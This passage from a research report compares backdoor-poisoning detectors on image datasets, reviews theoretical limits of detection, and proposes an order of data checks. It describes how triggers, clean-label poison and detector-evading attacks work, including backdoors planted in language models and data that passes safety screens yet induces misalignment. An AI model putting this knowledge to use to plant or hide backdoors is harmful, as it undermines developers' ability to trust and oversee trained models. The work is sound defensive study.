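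Real remainders are never this simple, because 30 trusted pictures can't cover everything an aeroplane might look like, so SCR looks for a shift that many samples share instead of just flagging large remainders. When Yang and colleagues scored samples by the size of the remainder instead of its direction, the average true positive rate fell from over 99% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

The mixture matters just as much. When the class average replaced the mixture, SCR found 90.5% of the poison on CIFAR-10 but only 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. When the single most similar trusted picture replaced it, SCR found 18.1% on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets.

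For the fifth step, write *U* for the size of a class's shift. The class's score is

$$Z = \frac{U - \text{median}(U)}{\text{MAD}(U)},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the classes from their median. A class goes on to the last step if its score is above 10. If the median shift is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.01, a class with a shift of 0.15 scores 5 and passes as clean, while one with a shift of 0.35 scores 25.

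The threshold in the last step also depends on the trusted samples. The formula sets it about 2.5 standard deviations above their average score when there are 30 per class, but would set it about eight above with only three per class. This helps explain why SCR did worse with few trusted samples.

### Average results, and the failures behind them

The tests used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. Five of the rivals appeared in earlier sections: SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, confusion training, and Beatrix with sharpness-aware training. The other three were new:

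- PSBD switches off random parts of the network and flags samples whose predictions hardly change.
- FLARE collects unusual activity from all the hidden layers and divides the whole dataset into two clusters.
- AGPD compares the directions in which samples would change the network's activity during training.

The table shows each detector's average true positive rate followed by its average false positive rate, both in percent. The last column counts the tests, out of 30, in which the detector found less than 80% of the poison, which Yang and colleagues treat as a failure.

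| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 0 |
| Confusion training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 | 7 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 | 11 |
| PSBD | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 | 12 |
| AGPD | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 | 12 |
| SCAn | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 | 13 |
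| Beatrix, sharpness-aware | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 | 14 |
| Beatrix | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 | 16 |
| FLARE | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 | 17 |

Every rival detector failed on at least one attack in each dataset. Many found either nearly all of an attack's poison or nearly none, which is hard to see from averages of half or three-quarters. On CIFAR-10, PSBD found more than 90% of the poison in nine attacks and less than 15% in the other three, which were all clean-label. Confusion training failed seven times, and in six of those cases it found none of the poison.

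SCAn identified the poisoned class in 17 of the 30 tests, and in those it always found at least 90% of the poison with almost no false alarms. In the other 13, it didn't identify the class and so found no poison. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded against all four attacks with 5% poison but only one of the eight with 1% or 2%. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced AGPD, similarly found that SCAn identified the right class less than 20% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

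### The same attack on another dataset

A detector that works well on one dataset may fail on another. Yang and colleagues tested an attack that makes small changes to the waves in a picture, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Confusion training found all of the poison on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but none on CIFAR-100. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the picture and the poisoning rate was 1%, AGPD found 97.8% of the poison on CIFAR-10, 99.4% on CIFAR-100 and none on Tiny ImageNet.

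Part of the reason is that the same overall poisoning rate produces a much higher rate within the target class on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Relabelling 5% of CIFAR-10 adds 2,500 pictures to a class of about 5,000. Relabelling 5% of CIFAR-100 adds 2,500 pictures to a class of only about 500, so poisoned pictures outnumber clean ones five to one.

When most of a class is poisoned, a detector can mistake the clean samples for the poisoned ones. SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples in these tests, and its results are consistent with flagging exactly that many samples. In the patch attack on Tiny ImageNet, the target class held 1,000 poisoned pictures and about 500 clean ones. SPECTRE flagged 508 of the poisoned pictures, and its false positive rate implies that it also flagged about 490 clean ones. That is nearly every clean picture in the class, apparently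 because clean pictures were the minority.

Even some of the successes are doubtful. SPECTRE passed the 80% threshold on the CIFAR-100 patch attack by finding 82.8% of the poison, but 2,500 pictures chosen at random from that class would have included about 83% of it.

Activation clustering, which Yang and colleagues did not include, also fails when there is too much poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) ran it five times on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, and it flagged none of the 50,000 pictures in any run. Spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than chance. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, spectral signatures had AUCs between 0.894 and 0.986, and combining the two methods gave an AUC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate.

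The zero on CIFAR-10 is probably not due to chance, because the AGPD paper found the same. At high poisoning rates, activation clustering missed all the poison in each of ten attacks with a single target class. Relabelling 10% of CIFAR-10 leaves about half of the target class poisoned, and activation clustering treats an even split as a sign of a clean class. When the paper spread the attack over five target classes, which leaves less poison in each, the average true positive rate rose to 86.9%.

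### What class screening does for SCR

SCR's low false positive rates depend almost entirely on its fifth step, class screening. Without this step, the rates rose from at most 1.96% to between 47% and 63%.

The cause is a kind of overfitting. The algorithm searches for the direction in which the suspect samples are most clearly shifted, and with so many features it will find one even in a clean class. The trusted samples were not used to choose that direction, so they extend less far along it, and a threshold based on them is too low for the suspect samples.

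The same problem must affect the classes that reach the last step. The threshold is meant to flag about 1% of the clean samples there, or about 50 pictures in a CIFAR-10 class. The average false positive rate of 1.96% corresponds to about 950 pictures. If most of them come from the target class, SCR discards nearly a fifth of that class's clean pictures. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where a class has only 500 pictures, the share would be over 40%. Even an overall rate of 0.2% can mean losing much of one class.

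### Retraining after the filter

Yang and colleagues removed the flagged samples and trained new networks on the rest. They compared this with removing exactly the poisoned samples, and with removing as many random samples from each class as SCR had removed.

| Dataset | Attack success: random removal / SCR / exact removal | Accuracy on target class: SCR / exact removal |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.56% / 0.54% / 1.11% | 92.95% / 95.26% |
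| CIFAR-100 | 66.52% / 0.08% / 0.20% | 86.33% / 89.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.59% / 0.12% / 1.12% | 85.78% / 88.22% |

SCR stopped the attacks, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of exact removal. Accuracy on the target class fell by 2.3 to 3.6 points, which is consistent with the loss of clean pictures. These figures are noisy, though. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained on the original clean data scored 82.00% on the target class, lower than either network trained on filtered data.

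The attacks succeeded slightly less often after SCR than after exact removal, probably because a network trained on fewer aeroplanes labels fewer images as aeroplanes, with or without a trigger. The difference doesn't show that SCR removed more poison.

### How far to trust the ranking

SCR's perfect record comes from a test by Yang and colleagues, who developed it, and it would be surprising if that record held in somebody else's test. Three other detectors did better in their own papers than in this test. *PSBD* (2024) reported that all its rivals failed on some attacks, while PSBD always found at least 80% of the poison, averaging 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on Tiny ImageNet. In the test by Yang and colleagues, its averages were 74.1% and 53.0%. AGPD's averages fell from 96.7% and 99.9% in its own paper to 71.2% and 63.9%. *FLARE* (2024) describes its method as effective against 22 attacks,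 but it had the most failures of any detector in the test.

This can happen without bad faith, because test settings can affect the scores. *PSBD* mostly used a poisoning rate of 10%, as did the AGPD paper for dirty-label attacks. Zhang and colleagues gave their sharpness-aware version of Beatrix 250 trusted samples per class, and it found at least 95.5% of the poison in every CIFAR-10 attack. With 30 per class and different attacks, it averaged 83.2%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which tests models rather than samples, links competing detectors' lower scores to the low poisoning rates it used.

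Some differences between tests have no obvious explanation. For an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each picture, at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Beatrix caught 16.8% of the poison, while Yang and colleagues found that it caught 87.9% with far fewer trusted samples. This gap between two tests of the same detector is wider than most gaps between detectors in the table.

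The choice of attacks also limits what the ranking can show:

- **One target class.** SCR's screening looks for a class that differs from the rest. If an attack targets every class, they may all shift together and none would stand out. SCAn has the same weakness, and it found nothing in any of the attacks on several classes in the AGPD paper.
- **Strong backdoors.** Yang and colleagues kept only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, and dropped three clean-label attacks from the two larger tests for this reason. Weakly learned backdoors are harder to find, and one that works half the time is still a problem.
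- **Small pictures.** The largest were 64 by 64 pixels.
- **Trusted samples.** Thirty per class is easy for ten classes, but 1,000 classes would need 30,000 trusted pictures.

All three datasets also have classes of equal size, which is rare outside research. *RPP* tested detectors on versions of CIFAR-10 with one large class and nine small ones, and relabelled pictures from the small classes as the large one. In a patch attack, confusion training found 75.1% of the poison when the large class was twice the size of each of the others, and none when it was 100 times the size.

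RPP's own detector adds random noise to each picture and flags those whose predictions change least. The imbalance affected it less, but its average true positive rate over ten attacks still fell from 91% to 71%, with false positive rates of 11% and 13%. An inspector with data this uneven could not rely on results from balanced datasets.

### What a review of 183 papers found

Weak testing is common in this field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, including ones that repair a finished model. About 73% tested their defence only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long it takes to run. Yang and colleagues did fairly well by these standards. They used three datasets, four network designs and several clean-label attacks, checked what happens on unpoisoned data, and tried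 an attack designed against SCR.

Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Spectral signatures did badly. After filtering on CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded 41.4% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 95.3% at a rate of 20%. On ImageNet-1K, they succeeded at least 83.5% of the time, and accuracy fell from between 58% and 82% without a defence to about 15%.

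The number of classes may explain the lost accuracy. Spectral signatures removes samples from every class according to the total amount of poison, which can exceed the size of a small class. In *PSBD*'s tests on Tiny ImageNet, the method flagged 48% of the poisoned images and 50% of the clean ones in most attacks, so it discarded half the dataset roughly at random.

A defence can work better on a larger dataset. Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, where it kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1.5%. On the smaller CIFAR-100, it left models with about 12% accuracy, and attacks succeeded up to 68.3% of the time.

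Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably made some defences look worse than they are. But an inspector who doesn't know the attack has no good way to choose better settings. They also repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times and found that attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Yang and colleagues averaged ten runs but did not report the spread, which they describe as small.

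### When only the last layers are trained

Nearly all these tests assume that the developer trains the whole network. Many developers instead download an *encoder*, a network that already turns pictures into useful features, and train only a few new layers on top. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors in this situation in *Secure Transfer Learning*. They froze an encoder trained on similar photographs and trained three layers on top of it, using a CIFAR-10 set in which 20% of the target class was poisoned.

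Two of the six detectors, STRIP and ASSET, have not appeared earlier in this report. STRIP blends each picture with others and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. ASSET, like confusion training, trains the model in opposite directions on trusted and suspect data. ASSET and confusion training both had 1,000 trusted samples.

| Detector | Patch: true / false positive rate | Patch: attack success after | Blended pattern: true / false positive rate | Blended pattern: attack success after |
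|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 92.2% | – | 89.1% |
| STRIP | 6.1% / 6.2% | 87.2% | 6.0% / 5.2% | 83.0% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% / 5.6% | 76.0% | 0.0% / 6.9% | 82.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% / 37.2% | 59.2% | 64.5% / 36.8% | 39.2% |
| SPECTRE | 22.2% / 37.9% | 74.8% | 29.4% / 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Confusion training | 0.0% / – | 92.2% | 0.0% / – | 89.1% |
| ASSET | 32.2% / 1.2% | 64.7% | 22.9% / 1.5% | 87.1% |

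No detector came close to removing the backdoor, although the two attacks tested are among the oldest and simplest. SPECTRE flagged clean pictures more often than poisoned ones.

Poisoned samples stand out in a network's features because training on them increases the trigger's influence on those features. A frozen encoder is not trained on the poisoned data, so an image of a dog with a white square keeps roughly the features of a dog, and the new layers can do little to cluster the poisoned images. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained the entire network on the same kind of data, a clear boundary appeared between poisoned and clean samples. Confusion training failed for a related reason. The few trainable layers could not unlearn the ordinary content, so many clean samples kept a low loss.

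SCR also takes its features from a network trained on the suspect data, so it may well face the same difficulty. A developer with enough computing power could train a network from scratch just for the inspection, but people often download an encoder because they lack that power.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose looking for clean samples instead of poisoned ones. Their method starts with a few pictures from each class that belong to the class's largest group in several layers and keep the same nearest neighbours throughout, then gradually adds more. The largest-group rule assumes that most of the class is clean. In the CIFAR-100 tests, where 2,500 relabelled pictures were added to a class of 500, the largest group could be the poison.

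## Is there poisoned data that no inspection can identify?

Almost every detector in the side-by-side tests failed on some attack, but a better detector might succeed. Several researchers have tried to prove what any detector could achieve. Their results show that nobody can recognise every possible poison from the data alone. Inspectors can do much better if they can assume something about the clean data, the trigger or its effect on the model.

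### A planted pattern can match a natural one

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Statistical methods for removing planted samples offer guarantees only if the inspector knows how clean data is distributed. Nobody has such a description for photographs.
2. An attacker can use a trigger that already occurs in clean data, if only rarely.
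3. Some features of clean data work as triggers although nobody planted them.
4. The same dataset could therefore come from an attacker or from ordinary collection. A detector that has only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases.
5. To call a pattern poison, the inspector has to assume something about clean data or about the attack.

To illustrate the second premise, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures with hats as cats. For the third premise, they cite tennis balls, which make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet classify a picture as "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, and the birthday-cake trigger in CC3M is another example.

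These examples support the argument to different degrees. A model that relies on antlers to recognise deer has learned something true, and removing every picture with antlers would make it worse. The hats are more troubling, because a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label. Dirty-label poison gives the inspector more evidence, because a dog labelled "aeroplane" is mislabelled whether or not an attacker put it there.

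The argument is also about where a pattern came from, which may not matter to a developer. Someone who doesn't want hats to affect the model can remove or relabel the pictures without knowing whether anyone planted them.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since an inspector has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger has a stronger effect on the model than any other feature in the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of a sample, such as "contains a white square". Write *g*(*k*) for how strongly a model favours the given label of samples with the feature, on average, when exactly *k* training samples have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

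$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

A working backdoor must have high strength at some point. The model doesn't give triggered pictures the attacker's label when it is trained without the poisoned samples, but does when it is trained with all of them, so *g* has to rise somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a detector to flag the weaker one first.

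The detection procedure has five steps:

1. The inspector trains a very large number of models, each on a random half of the suspect data.
2. For each sample *i*, the inspector fits a linear formula that predicts how strongly a model favours its label from which samples were in the training half. The weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the effect of including sample *j*.
3. The inspector looks for a group of samples that strongly support each other's labels.
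4. The inspector repeats the search from many random starting points and for several group sizes, and gives a high score to samples that often end up in the final group.
5. The inspector removes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new model.

For a group *G* of *p* samples in a dataset of *n*, the third step tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j \in G} w_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j \notin G} w_{ij}\Big).$$

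This is the average effect that members of the group have on each other, minus the average effect that other samples have on them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned samples are the group with the highest value if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate enough. Finding that group exactly can take far too long, so they start with a random group and swap samples in and out for as long as this increases the value, a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover.

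The filter was tested eight times on CIFAR-10, four times against dirty-label attacks and four times against clean-label attacks, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. The models classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered pictures correctly before filtering, and between 83.1% and 85.1% afterwards. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because the filter removed at least 10% of the data each time. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 85% of the removed pictures must have been clean.

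A rival method assumes that poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean ones. It did slightly better in six of the tests, but in the last one, a clean-label attack, the model still misclassified 28.7% of the triggered pictures. Clean-label poison can break this assumption because a picture of a real aeroplane with a square added in the corner still helps the model recognise aeroplanes.

The strongest-feature assumption also failed once. In a dirty-label attack with 5% poison, half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore almost zero, and the AUC for identifying the poison from feature strength was 0.609. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 0.993. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by measuring the strength of a trigger they already knew, which an inspector couldn't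 do.

The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Each test required 100,000 trained models, and an inspector would have to train them all again to try another fraction of the data.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no single method can determine in every case whether an attacker has poisoned a dataset, a no-free-lunch theorem they present in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*.

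The paper compares three inspectors with different amounts of information. The first has only the trained model and some clean samples, the second has the training data and some clean samples, and the third has the training data and knows the exact probability of every possible clean sample. The theorem applies to the third inspector, so it also applies to the other two, who know less, however many clean samples they have.

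Write |𝒳| for the number of different samples that could exist, *N* for the size of the dataset and *α* for the detector's error rate, averaged over clean and poisoned datasets. Random guessing gives an *α* of 0.5. The number *β* limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. At a *β* of 0.001, someone who knew both distributions could tell a single poisoned sample from a clean one with an average error of at most 0.05%. A detector that works for every such pair of distributions needs

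$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

For large |𝒳|, this is roughly the square root of *β*|𝒳| ln(1/2*α*). If the number of possible samples is infinite, no amount of data is enough, and for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a million different samples are all equally likely in clean data, and an attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them and draws all the poison from those. Each poisoned sample is ordinary, so the inspector can notice something only when samples repeat. The chance of a repeat among 40 poisoned samples is about even, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

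Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum with *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 0.001 for several datasets, including Adult (census records), Heart Disease (medical records) and Iris (flower measurements).

| Dataset | Possible samples | Minimum size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256<sup>3072</sup> | 10<sup>3697</sup> |
| MNIST | 256<sup>784</sup> | 10<sup>942</sup> |
| Adult | 10<sup>21.86</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
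| Heart Disease | 10<sup>13.51</sup> | 10<sup>5</sup> |
| Iris | 10<sup>6.35</sup> | about 60 |

Of these, only Iris, with 150 flowers, is large enough. But passing the minimum doesn't guarantee that a detector exists. For that, Pichler and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which *γ* is the poisoning rate. Solved for the size of the dataset, it guarantees the third inspector an error rate of at most *α* when

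$$N > \frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}|}{\alpha}.$$

This exception applies when the "alphabet", the set of possible samples, is small. If only ten different samples are possible and 10% of the data is poisoned, about 30,000 samples are enough for an error rate of 5%, because the inspector can count how often each possible sample occurs. For the Iris dataset at the same poisoning rate, the guarantee would require more than four quadrillion flowers, even at an error rate of 10%.

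The numbers for images make the problem look worse than it is, because they count every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and the theorem allows any clean distribution. Real photographs have far more structure. The theorem also doesn't require the poison to work. In the example with a million samples, the 1,000 secret ones need not have anything in common, so a model might learn no trigger from them.

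Pichler and colleagues show, in a small example, that an attack can change a classifier and still pass a particular test. The attacker knew which combination of measurements the detector examined and kept the distribution of that combination unchanged. The test result was not significant (*p* = 0.24), although about half of the 150 samples were poisoned. A different test might have caught this attack, but the attacker could then have adapted to that test.

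They also prove that an inspector can do well when the range of possible distributions is narrow enough. If clean samples alone are enough to learn which datasets don't belong, an inspector with many clean samples does almost as well as someone who knows both distributions exactly. However, it is hard to justify assuming that narrower range.

### Filtering is about as hard as robust training

An inspector could narrow the range by listing the triggers an attacker might use. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, by Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum, examines this case for two classes and dirty-label poison.

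In their analysis, a backdoor is possible only if the model can learn an extra rule about inputs that never occur in clean data, without changing its answers on clean data. They call this ability *memorisation capacity*. A linear classifier has some if one pixel is always black in clean pictures, the special case that Peinemann and colleagues used for their one-sample attack. Some linear classifiers whose clean data fills the whole space of possible inputs have zero capacity, so they cannot be backdoored. When a backdoor is possible, the number of poisoned samples that is enough to plant it depends on the complexity of the model, not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with the nearly constant number that Souly and colleagues found in language models.

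The inspector can then use *robust training*, which trains a model to label each sample correctly even when any trigger on the list is added. Suppose the suspect data contains ordinary dogs labelled "dog" and a few dogs with a white square labelled "aeroplane". Robust training requires the model to label an ordinary dog "dog" even with the square added, which conflicts with the poisoned labels. If there is enough poison, the training loss stays high, so the inspector can use a high loss as a warning. If the loss becomes low, the model already resists the trigger.

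Manoj and Blum prove that filtering and robust training are closely linked in both directions:

- **From filtering to robust training.** Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned. If a filter keeps nearly all the clean samples and removes enough poison for robust training to reach a low loss, the resulting model also resists the triggers on new data.
- **From robust training to filtering.** If a training method produces a resistant model even when a share 2*α* of the data is poisoned, an inspector can turn it into a filter for data with a share *α*, up to one sixth. Intuitively, a resistant model disagrees with the labels of poisoned samples, which gives them away.

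The proofs assume that every clean label is correct, that a trigger never changes the correct label, and that the inspector has enough clean samples and a list containing the attacker's trigger. The inspector must also carry out robust training, which can take an impractical amount of computing. The result therefore shows that a solution to one task would largely solve the other, not that either task is easy. It doesn't cover clean-label poison, whose labels a resistant model would accept.

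### Poison that works leaves evidence

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, appear to contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. They prove that an attack that works is always detectable. Their test compares a model trained on trusted data with one trained on suspect data:

1. For each input, the inspector calculates how well every possible label fits according to each model, compared with samples whose labels are known.
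2. The inspector keeps all the labels that fit well enough, which gives one set of plausible labels per model. This is called *conformal prediction*.
3. If the two sets have no label in common, the inspector flags the input.

The threshold *ε* determines how often a set may leave out the true label. If both datasets are clean and independent, both sets contain the true label with probability at least (1 − *ε*)². With *ε* = 0.05, the inspector would therefore flag at most 9.75% of clean inputs.

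Given a picture of a dog with a white square, the model trained on poisoned data accepts only the label "aeroplane", which the trusted model rejects. The two models' sets of accepted labels therefore can't overlap, so the test flags the picture. Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack as one that causes this difference, which makes the proof much less surprising than its conclusion. A weak attack may not meet the definition.

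The two theorems are compatible because they cover different situations. The no-free-lunch theorem includes poison that has no effect on a model, and its inspector has to judge the dataset without seeing any triggered test inputs. Esfandiari and colleagues consider only poison that changes the model's answers, and they test inputs that contain the trigger. Their inspector needs enough trusted data to train a comparison model, but they don't know the minimum amount.

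In their experiments, the trusted data was the entire clean training set. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the test missed 1.4% of 500 triggered pictures and flagged 1.6% of 500 clean ones. At 0.01%, it missed 6.4% of triggered pictures, and the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. These poisoning rates aren't comparable with those in other studies, because the researchers chose new pictures to poison in every epoch. At 0.01%, they poisoned five pictures per epoch, or up to 1,000 different pictures over 200 epochs.

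The test also flagged 9.8% of the triggered pictures when neither model had learned from poison. The patch apparently made these pictures so unusual that no label fitted well, which means a small part of the detection rate does not come from a backdoor.

An owner who has a clean copy of a dataset could find later changes by comparing the files. The test would be more useful for new data on the same subject. It would still probably miss clean-label samples, because both models should classify a real aeroplane with a square as "aeroplane". It could catch them only indirectly, by flagging a dog image with the same square.

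### Can an attacker plant a rule that nobody else can learn?

Digital signatures are easy to produce with the secret key and practically impossible to produce without it. A backdoor whose triggers followed a similar rule would be very hard to defend against, because the attacker could keep producing new triggers that nobody else could predict. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers can't plant such a rule through the labels of poisoned samples.

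The attacker trains a model on labelled examples until the backdoor activates for triggers and not for other inputs. That model is now a classifier for the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good classifier. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93%. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but on new inputs both sides' models scored about 50%, the same as random guessing.

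The same pattern held for three published attacks on text. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% for a trigger based on grammar, 79% and 80% for one based on writing style, and 90% and 88% for BITE, which spreads its trigger over many ordinary words.

These results are about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples already labelled as triggered or not. An inspector looking for poison doesn't have those labels, and getting them is the main problem. Kaneko separates reconstruction from detecting whether a backdoor exists. The proof therefore doesn't weaken the argument about natural features or the no-free-lunch theorem. Reconstruction could help after an incident, when investigators have collected enough triggers to learn the rule and search the training data for more.

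Kaneko also tried to get the labels from a backdoored model, with an existing method that searches for likely triggers. The trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear in the text. With one or two phrases, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

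The proof assumes that the defender can examine the whole model and that the attacker puts information about the rule only in the labels. Other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors by changing a model's weights directly or by tampering with the randomness used in training. Inspecting the training data can't reveal these backdoors because the data doesn't contain them.

### What each kind of detector has to assume

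Some poisoned text survived all eleven data-level defences tested in *Phantom Transfer*. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. Both results show that passing current filters is weak evidence that data is safe, though neither proves that every possible filter would fail.

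Developers can also limit the effect of poison without identifying it. One approach that Khaddaj and colleagues discuss splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A poisoned sample can then affect only the model trained on its part, so a few poisoned samples can't change a clear majority. But the approach assumes that every feature the models need occurs in more samples than the attacker can poison. Rare features are often important, so accuracy falls, and the guarantee holds only for small amounts of poison.

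The table lists what the main kinds of detector need and where each can fail.

| Detector | What the inspector has to assume | Where this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of pixels, positions or words | The trigger repeats in a form the inspector counts, and much more often than in clean data | Triggers that are common in clean data, such as an open drawer |
| Feature clustering and spectral signatures | The model has learned the trigger, and this separates poisoned samples more than natural differences separate clean ones | Weakly learned triggers, frozen encoders and distinct natural subgroups |
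| Local-density scores | Poisoned samples have more space around them than clean ones | Large, tight groups of poisoned samples |
| Loss during training | The model learns poisoned samples at a different speed from clean ones, in a way the inspector can recognise | Triggers that imitate the normal features of a class |
| Comparison with a clean reference set | The trusted samples contain no trigger and cover most of the normal variation | Rare clean samples, and too few trusted ones |
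| Search for the strongest feature | The trigger affects the model more than any natural feature does, at the amount of data tested | So much poison that adding more has no effect |
| Robust training | The attacker's trigger is on the inspector's list, and poisoned labels are wrong | Unexpected triggers and clean-label poison |
| Conformal comparison of two models | The inspector has enough trusted data for a second model, and the attack clearly changes the answers for the inputs tested | Weak attacks, and clean-label samples in the training data |

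## How much protection does inspection give as a first line of defence?

Even where a detector can recognise the poison, poisoned samples are usually so rare that most of the samples it flags are clean.

### What a flagged sample is worth

Suppose 100 of a million samples are poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 99 of the poisoned samples and 9,999 of the clean ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged samples is poisoned.

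Deleting everything the detector flags removes 1% of the clean data and leaves one poisoned sample in the dataset. This is a good result if the inspector only wants to clean the data.

The flags are almost worthless as evidence of an attack. An unpoisoned dataset of the same size would produce about 10,000 flags, only 98 fewer than the poisoned one. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 by chance, so the inspector couldn't tell the two datasets apart even if they knew the exact false positive rate. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the flagged samples to be poisoned.

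Records of where each sample came from can make the same flags much more informative. Suppose the million samples come from 10,000 websites, with 100 samples from each. The detector should wrongly flag about one sample per site. If all the poison came from one site, the detector would flag 99 of that site's 100 samples, which would be hard to miss. In real data, a site with unusual content would also get many false alarms, and an attacker might use several sites.

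An inspector can also run two detectors. Suppose each finds 80% of the poison and flags 1% of the clean samples, and their errors are independent. Deleting everything that either detector flags would remove 96 of the 100 poisoned samples and about 19,900 clean ones. Reviewing only the samples that both flag would mean checking 64 poisoned and about 100 clean ones, which one person could do in an hour. Deleting is better for cleaning the data, and reviewing is better for investigating. Real detectors tend to miss the same weakly learned triggers, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

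### Counting what remains

The share of poisoned samples that a filter removes can be a misleading measure of protection, because the number left behind also matters. A filter that catches 95% of 10,000 poisoned samples leaves 500, while one that catches 70% of 300 leaves 90. Only the second filter leaves fewer than the 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments.

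An inspector doesn't know how many samples were poisoned to begin with, but can limit the number by capping how many samples each source contributes.

### A workable order of checks

Checks that don't need a trained model are a sensible place to start, because they use few resources and make the later checks easier. The table gives one possible order.

| Check | Main cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
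|---|---|---|---|
| Source records and file hashes | Record-keeping, and reading every file once | Files that changed after publication, and other samples from a known bad source | Poison already present at publication |
| Duplicate search | Some computing time | Near-copies, especially with different labels | A trigger added to many different samples |
| Raw statistics | Some computing time, and an estimate of what is normal | Patterns, words or positions that occur too often | Faint triggers and triggers that are common in clean data |
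| Feature-based screening | At least one training run, and often a clean reference set | Triggers that the model has learned well | Weakly learned triggers |
| Human review | Staff time | Wrong labels and visible triggers | Faint clean-label triggers |
| Retraining | Another full training run | Backdoors for which too little poison remains | Backdoors for which enough poison remains |
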